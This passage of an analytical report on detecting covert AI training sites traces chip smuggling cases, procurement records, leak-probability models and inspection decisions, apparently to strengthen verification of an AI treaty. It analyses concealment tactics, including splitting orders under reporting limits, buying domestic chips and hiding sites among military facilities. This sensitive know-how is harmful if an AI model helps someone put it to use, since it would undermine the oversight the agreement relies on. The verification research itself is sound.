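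A front company can handle a large share of a project. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro co-founder and two others diverted about $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese buyers through one company in Southeast Asia. At the prices above, that is 5,600 to 8,100 servers, or roughly half of what the example site needs. According to The Next Web, the alleged scheme also involved swapping serial numbers. If so, a verifier who relied on a serial number could follow the wrong machine.

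Loans secured by AI hardware are too common to be suspicious in themselves. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* forecasts that AI debt will grow from hundreds of billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 to about $7.1 trillion by 2029. But to know exactly what they could seize if the borrower stops paying, lenders ask for serial numbers and an address, which a verifier also wants.

Payments in dollars are more useful to investigators because a dollar transfer between two foreign countries usually passes through a bank in the United States, where the authorities can demand the records. Those records would show the front company's name and the amount, though not necessarily what the company bought.

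Commercial firms collect shipping records and sell access to them. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), another Reuters report, cites records from one such firm, ImportGenius. The records show that the Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. One supplier was a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia chips.

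### The Shanghai rack

In November 2026 reporters followed a trail of this kind backward, from a loan in Shanghai to a manufacturer in Taiwan, while looking into the business connections of Alice Huang. She founded Megaspeed in 2023 and built it into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had just resigned because of his relationship with her, and he returned to the job 11 days later.

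*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, describes how a company named Shanghai Shuoyao offered hardware at a data center complex called the Yangtze River Delta Project as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The bank's filings included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required an American license. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that these racks were too big to smuggle. They stand two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

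Stan (2026) explains in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that the reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to name the buyer. Three days later, it said it had traced the number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) adds that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample with the required export license but has not published the license.

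Other records pointed to the same complex. In late 2025, a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. When it took the loan, it listed one server with Blackwell chips and 32 with H200s, an earlier restricted model.

Reuters searched a Chinese central bank registry of equipment used as loan collateral and found up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, much of the hardware at the Shanghai complex. One lease described 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a total computing power of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That is about 0.97 petaflops per chip, very close to the rating shared by Nvidia's H100 and H800. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until late 2023, so the records don't show that the chips were illegal. They also give no date or route for the import.

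The evidence for the Blackwell rack is stronger, but it is still only a number on paper, and none of the reports describes anyone seeing the rack in Shanghai. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report, Gigabyte is still investigating whether the rack was the one it had shipped to Malaysia. The Malaysian customer's name is unknown, as is how the rack might have traveled from there to Shanghai. According to Voltgrid News, Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment to the complex.

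| Company | Connection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte | Built the rack | The rack should not have ended up in Shanghai, and the company doesn't know how it did |
| Shanghai Shuoyao | Offered the rack as collateral | Its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" |
| Megaspeed | Its founder has links to the complex | It denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025 |
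| Tencent | Announced a partnership to develop the complex in 2020 | It never owned or operated the complex and never did business with Megaspeed |
| Nvidia | Made the chips | No response to Reuters |

On November 23, four days before Bloomberg's report, the US Commerce Department barred Megaspeed and six other companies from buying American technology without a license. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department didn't say in the rule that they had done so. Megaspeed says it follows all relevant laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

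The case is encouraging for a verifier because a few reporters traced a rack from a loan document to its manufacturer without any official powers. But they traced only one rack, and the example site would need about 600. They also traced it about a year after it left Taiwan, by which time a covert site could have finished its training run. They had the serial number only because a company wanted a loan and had no reason to hide the rack from its bank, whereas a secret state project would not need to borrow.

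### The Khan network

Secret programs have long bought equipment through intermediaries. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and supplier lists home, and from 1976 he ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. The laboratory's agents bought parts from European companies, often legally, because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than their components.

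In 1978 the agents ordered inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, from a British factory and said they were for a textile mill. By most accounts, a German trader who had lost the follow-up order tipped off a member of parliament. Britain restricted inverter exports within months, but Pakistan already had its first batch and found other suppliers.

Khan later used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For the Libyan order, a trader in Dubai had parts made in a Malaysian factory, whose managers said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy. Officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

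The intermediaries hid the customer from the manufacturers, but an intelligence agency could also recruit them. A Swiss engineer who supervised the work in Malaysia has said he was informing the CIA. The network had been selling for more than 15 years, and paper records alone had not stopped it.

An AI project would have to spend far more than Libya, whose order was worth roughly $100 million over several years. The example site's servers cost about 40 to 55 times as much. The project would have to either trust many intermediaries with its purchases or send billions of dollars through each of a few.

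### Searching trade data for networks

Two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), tested whether software could find illicit nuclear trade in public records. The usual approach is to draw each company as a point and each transaction as a line connecting two companies. A company that trades with a known smuggler, or shares an address with one, stands out even if its name is unfamiliar.

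NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that machine learning picked 50 new leads out of more than four million records during the two-year pilot. It also reports that the automated methods could find twice as many potentially high-risk companies and other entities as earlier manual work had, and could save analysts hundreds of hours. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities to an export control list.

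Fifty leads are few enough for a small team to check by hand. The ten listings show that American officials came to share the analysts' suspicions, although a listing doesn't prove illegal trade. It is impossible to say how many networks the software missed. NTI suggests that evading detection may one day be impossible. That seems too optimistic, because software can't find a purchase that never enters the data.

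For AI hardware, analysts could train similar software on known cases of chip smuggling. It would learn how commercial smugglers behave, but a government with its own shipping companies and diplomatic bags might behave differently.

### Applying money-laundering rules to AI hardware

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers and those customers' owners. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to a government office, which can compare reports from many banks. An agreement could extend these duties to companies that sell, finance, ship or host AI servers, to give verifiers the financial intelligence that Wasil et al. and Scher recommend.

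Gigabyte says it will use a new system to check its customers' origins and shareholders, Voltgrid News reports. It already required customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers, but if the serial number is right, the rack reached Shanghai anyway.

Suppose sellers had to report every order worth at least $10 million, and they reported 20,000 in a year, 50 of them for a covert project. If screening flagged 60 percent of those 50 and 2 percent of the rest, investigators would have about 430 flagged orders, of which 30, or one in 14, would be for the covert project. They could then look for flagged orders whose buyers share a director, an address or a freight forwarder.

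The project could avoid the reports by keeping every order below $10 million, but it would then need at least 380 to 560 orders to buy its servers. Hundreds of orders from new companies with similar paperwork would form a recognizable pattern. Banks already look for payments split to stay under reporting limits, because money launderers do the same.

Anti-money-laundering rules have a poor record. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. AI servers should be easier to track than money because they are bulky and have serial numbers.

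Sellers know only where a server is first shipped, so the rules would also have to cover the lenders who keep track of it later. If every lender had to register the serial number and location of each AI server pledged as collateral, a computer could compare the entries with the manufacturers' sales records. A rack sold to Malaysia and pledged in Shanghai would then raise an alert on the day of the loan.

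Such a database would be commercially sensitive, since it would show every company how fast its rivals were expanding. Manufacturers would probably accept it only if an independent body held the data and released only mismatches. The database would also miss buyers who paid in full without borrowing.

### When a state buys at home

A state can avoid most of these records by buying domestic chips through its own ministries and paying in its own currency. No foreign bank handles the payment, no customs officer sees the servers, and the manufacturer answers to the same government. China could do this with Huawei's chips. Huawei's revenue in 2024 was about $118 billion, so a $5 billion order would be roughly 4 percent of that, and the company could list the customer as a telecom operator in its accounts.

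Domestic purchases can sometimes be traced from abroad. Foreign reporters read the filings for the Shanghai loans, which were in yuan and between Chinese companies. The plans for the state-owned data center in Xinjiang were also in Chinese documents. But a government can classify such papers for a secret project, and since 2023 some Chinese providers of company data have restricted access from abroad.

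Chip shortages might reveal such a project. If the site needed 300,000 Huawei chips, other Chinese companies would wait longer for theirs, and their staff might ask where the missing chips had gone. A verifier could also look for missing chips without tracing payments. China's chip factories depend on foreign machines and, for some products, foreign memory, so the verifier could estimate how many chips they should be able to make and compare that with the number whose owners it knows.

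A country with no AI chip industry has to import its servers or rent them abroad, so foreign records may be the best evidence against it. The United States and China are the two states most able to train a frontier model in secret, and they are also the two that can keep most of the procurement records within their borders. The American government could place a classified order with Nvidia, and $4 billion of servers would be less than 2 percent of the company's annual revenue, which exceeds $200 billion.

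## Estimating the chance of discovery

A state that buys its chips at home can keep most of the purchase records away from a foreign verifier, but it still has to trust everyone who builds and runs the site. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a formula for estimating how long a group of a given size can keep a secret. Other estimates are based on the number of missing chips or on what satellites can see. None of these methods gives a reliable probability that a whole project will be discovered.

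### A formula for leaks

Grimes wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, which by his count would have required 411,000 people to keep quiet. His model gives everyone who knows a secret the same small probability, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know the secret, the probability that at least one of them exposes it within a year is

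φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the probability of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φ × t)

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders made public. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the scandal became public, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

| Secret | People, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
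|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unscientific forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 4 per million, 2,000 people who keep a secret for five years have a 4 percent chance of exposure. At 100 per million, the chance is about 60 percent by Grimes's formula and 63 percent by a simpler one, 1 − e^(−p × N × t). The two differ because Grimes treats φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as the expected number of leaks per year. His formula therefore never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people share the secret, while the simpler formula has no such limit.

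The next table applies the simpler formula to the example site, assuming two years of construction and one year of training. The headcounts cover the whole workforce, at the low and high estimates, and the tenth of it that would know or could guess that the site holds AI chips.

| People who could leak | 4 per million | 100 per million | 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 who know about the chips (low case) | 0.2% | 4% | 9% |
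| 410 who know about the chips (high case) | 0.5% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,300 workers (low case) | 2% | 32% | 62% |
| 4,100 workers (high case) | 5% | 71% | 95% |

The rows for all workers apply if the verifier needs only an address, perhaps because satellite images can supply the rest. They assume that everyone could leak for the full three years, though most builders leave much earlier. A reader pointed out that Grimes's original formula could not handle a changing headcount (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, which did not change his results for constant headcounts. If only current workers can leak, the low case at 100 per million falls from 32 percent to about 21 percent. But former builders still remember the address, so the true figure should lie between these two.

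### How far to trust the leak rate

These percentages depend heavily on p, and three cases are a poor basis for estimating it. Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which could make p too high. He acknowledges this but thinks his generous headcounts, which lower p, more than offset it. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,200 knew about it, the rate would be 100 per million, or 25 times his lowest, which is quite plausible.

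The Soviet biological weapons program, by contrast, suggests a lower leak rate. It involved more than 60,000 people and went about 17 years without a senior defector. For those figures, Grimes's method gives 0.7 leaks per million people per year, a sixth of his lowest rate, though most of those people did not know what their work was for.

Even with an exact headcount, one exposure reveals little about p. If a site is exposed after six years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time to exposure runs from less than two years to more than 200.

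Grimes's cases also ended in public exposure, while the owner of a covert site has to worry about a private tip to a foreign intelligence service. A tip can come much earlier, as it did from the Soviet sources in the American atomic bomb project, but the agency may not believe it. All three of Grimes's scandals happened in a country with independent courts and a free press, and workers who fear for their families may be far less likely to talk. Grimes also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would add to the total chance of discovery.

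People also differ from one another and change over time. Little Atoms, a British magazine, questioned why a person's probability of leaking should stay constant when some secrets matter less after a few years. Grimes kept the assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, and called the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for four years is as likely to talk in the fifth as a newcomer is in the first.

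Moods that a whole workforce shares may affect the chance of a leak more than differences between individuals do. If the expected number of leaks is one, the formula gives a 63 percent chance of at least one. But suppose the staff as a whole are equally likely to be loyal, with 0.1 expected leaks, or disaffected, with 1.9. The average is still one leak, but the chance of at least one falls to 47 percent.

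A low leak rate also limits how much a verifier can learn from hearing nothing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can add confidence that no secret AI development is taking place. If a site has a 32 percent chance of leaking within three years, hearing nothing in that time is 0.68 times as likely with a site as without one, ignoring false tips. A verifier who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of a site should lower that estimate only to 7 percent.

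### Combining weak signatures

More often than a clear leak, a verifier will have several weak clues. Likelihood ratios provide a way to combine them. The verifier starts with the odds that a site is covert and multiplies them by the ratio for each clue:

odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Suppose one of a country's 1,000 large data centers is a covert training site, so the odds that any particular center is the site start at 1 to 999. An analyst then notices four things about one center. The probabilities are invented.

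| Clue | Probability at a covert site | Probability at an ordinary site | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-capacity fiber link | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Armed guards and a closed road | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| More servers than the declared business needs | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Several cluster engineers living nearby | 40% | 2% | 20 |

The ratios multiply to 4,800, which raises the odds to 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83 percent.

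That calculation assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that an ordinary site with one of them is no more likely to have the others. But a single cause can produce all four. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 data centers do secret but lawful military work, and the four clues appear at 50, 90, 60 and 20 percent of such sites. Multiplying these gives 5.4 percent, so about one of the 20 military sites will have all four clues, while almost no civilian site will. The covert site has only a 4.8 percent chance of showing all four. A site with all four clues is therefore probably a military one, and the chance that it is covert is about 4 percent instead of 83. Each ratio in the table is still correct, but multiplying them was a mistake because the clues are not independent.

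More evidence of secrecy would hardly help, because the military site would produce it too. The verifier needs a clue that distinguishes AI training from other secret work, such as regular deliveries of replacement AI chips or a former colleague's account of why the engineers moved. If the clue is 50 times as likely at a covert training site as at a military one, the probability of covert training rises from 4 to 69 percent.

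Reports can share a cause as well. Curveball's roughly 100 reports, for example, together deserved no more weight than one man's word.

Shared causes can also raise the chance of missing a site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining detection methods raises the chance of success if the methods are independent of each other. Five independent methods that each find 30 percent of covert sites would together find 83 percent. But a state that builds on an old military base with domestic chips weakens most of the methods at once. If half the sites are protected this well, and each method finds 5 percent of them and 55 percent of the rest, each method still finds 30 percent overall, but the five together find only 60 percent.

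### How large a site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult to hide one at the top of that range, where the example site falls.

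The evidence for the lower threshold is thin. It comes from a single open-source project, a data center classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four that drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find. Recognizing an undisguised data center is also easier than searching a whole country for a disguised one.

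The threshold is based on power draw, so more computing fits below it as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After five years at that rate, a site with the same computing capacity as the example site would draw about 12 megawatts instead of 130.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, a course the group calls Plan A. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes in *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments would find existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Alexander reports an estimate that the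 governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The group estimates in its supplement on covert projects that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes the passage under Larsen's post on further work. The range is an 80 percent interval and assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. With the 20.2 million frontier chips that exist today, it comes to between 20,000 and 280,000 chips, and the example site falls within it. Alexander's remaining 1.5 percent is close to the upper end of 1.4 percent, but at one point he applies it to China's chips alone, which would mean far fewer chips.

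The same reader cites a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the hidden project, 15 times the example site. Even if that were 1.4 percent of the world's total, the total would exceed 100 million, so the scenario assumes a much larger stock than today's. A member of the team replied that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection. It therefore estimates how many chips a state could divert, and the state might still lose them if someone found the site.

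The group hopes that new ways to question people will help find projects later. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) favors developing lie detectors faster, provided the work is open and no single government or company controls the result. He also wants auditing tools that protect privacy. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, advise against developing better lie detectors.

Critics have focused on what a hidden project could do with its chips. The reader who cited the median doubted that it would be safe to overlook 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and asked what would stop a secret team from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. The team replied that methods, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects, so the plan restricts new methods and lets lawful computing grow. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra lawful computing "dry tinder",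 because companies could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Whether discovery comes in time

A verifier who finds the site after training has ended may be too late, because the weights could be anywhere by then. The useful figure is therefore the chance that a tip arrives early enough to act on. About 15 months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first visits to Soviet biological sites. The table uses the same delay for the example site. It also assumes that the leak rate is 100 per million and that any worker could reveal the secret from the start of construction.

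| Aim | Latest useful tip | Chance, 1,300 workers | Chance, 4,100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect before training starts | Month 9 | 9% | 26% |
| Inspect before training ends | Month 21 | 20% | 51% |
| Hear of the site before training ends | Month 36 | 32% | 71% |

With the low headcount, the chance of stopping the run before it starts is less than a third of the chance of hearing about it at all. The draft treaty's requirement to grant access within 24 hours would shorten the delay, but analysts would still need time to check the tip and persuade the other parties.

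How quickly verifiers must find a covert site depends on the danger they are trying to prevent. The example site would pass the lowest proposed training limit within hours of starting, so an agreement meant to stop any model above that limit leaves almost no time to find the site. A secret race to superintelligence might take much longer. Larsen estimates that having a tenth of the computing power makes the fastest phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which would give verifiers years to find it. That scenario assumes that lawful projects keep advancing, however. If an agreement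 froze their progress, a hidden site could take the lead much sooner.

Late discovery can still deter a state from cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, the penalty must be about three times the gain, and with a 71 percent chance, about 1.4 times. But a state that expects discovery only after it has the model also expects to keep much of the gain, and one that believes the model would make it dominant may not fear any penalty.

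### False alarms and the case for an inspection

Waiting for stronger evidence takes time, but acting on weak evidence leads to needless inspections. Inspectors may see military secrets, and the inspected state may accuse them of spying. After several mistakes, the other parties may stop approving inspection requests.

If P is the probability that a site is covert, B the harm that a timely inspection would prevent and C the cost of a needless one, an inspection is worthwhile when

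P × B > (1 − P) × C

An inspection requires much less evidence than an accusation. If B is 50 times C, an inspection is worthwhile at any probability above about 2 percent. The site with all four clues is therefore worth inspecting at 4 percent, even though it probably isn't a covert training site.

The draft treaty's cap of 20 inspections a year in any one country is a tighter limit. By the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a country with a tenth of the world's data centers would have 34 to 133 that draw more than 10 megawatts, and the verifier could visit at least 15 percent of them each year. It would have 1,000 to 3,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and the verifier could visit at most 2 percent of those. The list of candidates is longer still, because cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night. A state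 could lengthen it further by making harmless buildings look suspicious.

With so few visits, the verifier should ask for more than a general suspicion. A good case would include an exact location, at least two clues that don't share an innocent explanation, and something that points to AI in particular. A photograph of server serial numbers could meet the last requirement by itself, unlike an unusual power bill.

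The verifier might first ask the state to explain the building, since the servers would be hard to remove unnoticed in the meantime. A false explanation would give inspectors something definite to check. A refusal to let them in is weak evidence, because states also protect lawful military sites. If the owner of a covert site would refuse 95 percent of the time and the owner of a lawful military site half the time, a refusal raises the probability in the example only from 4 to about 8 percent.
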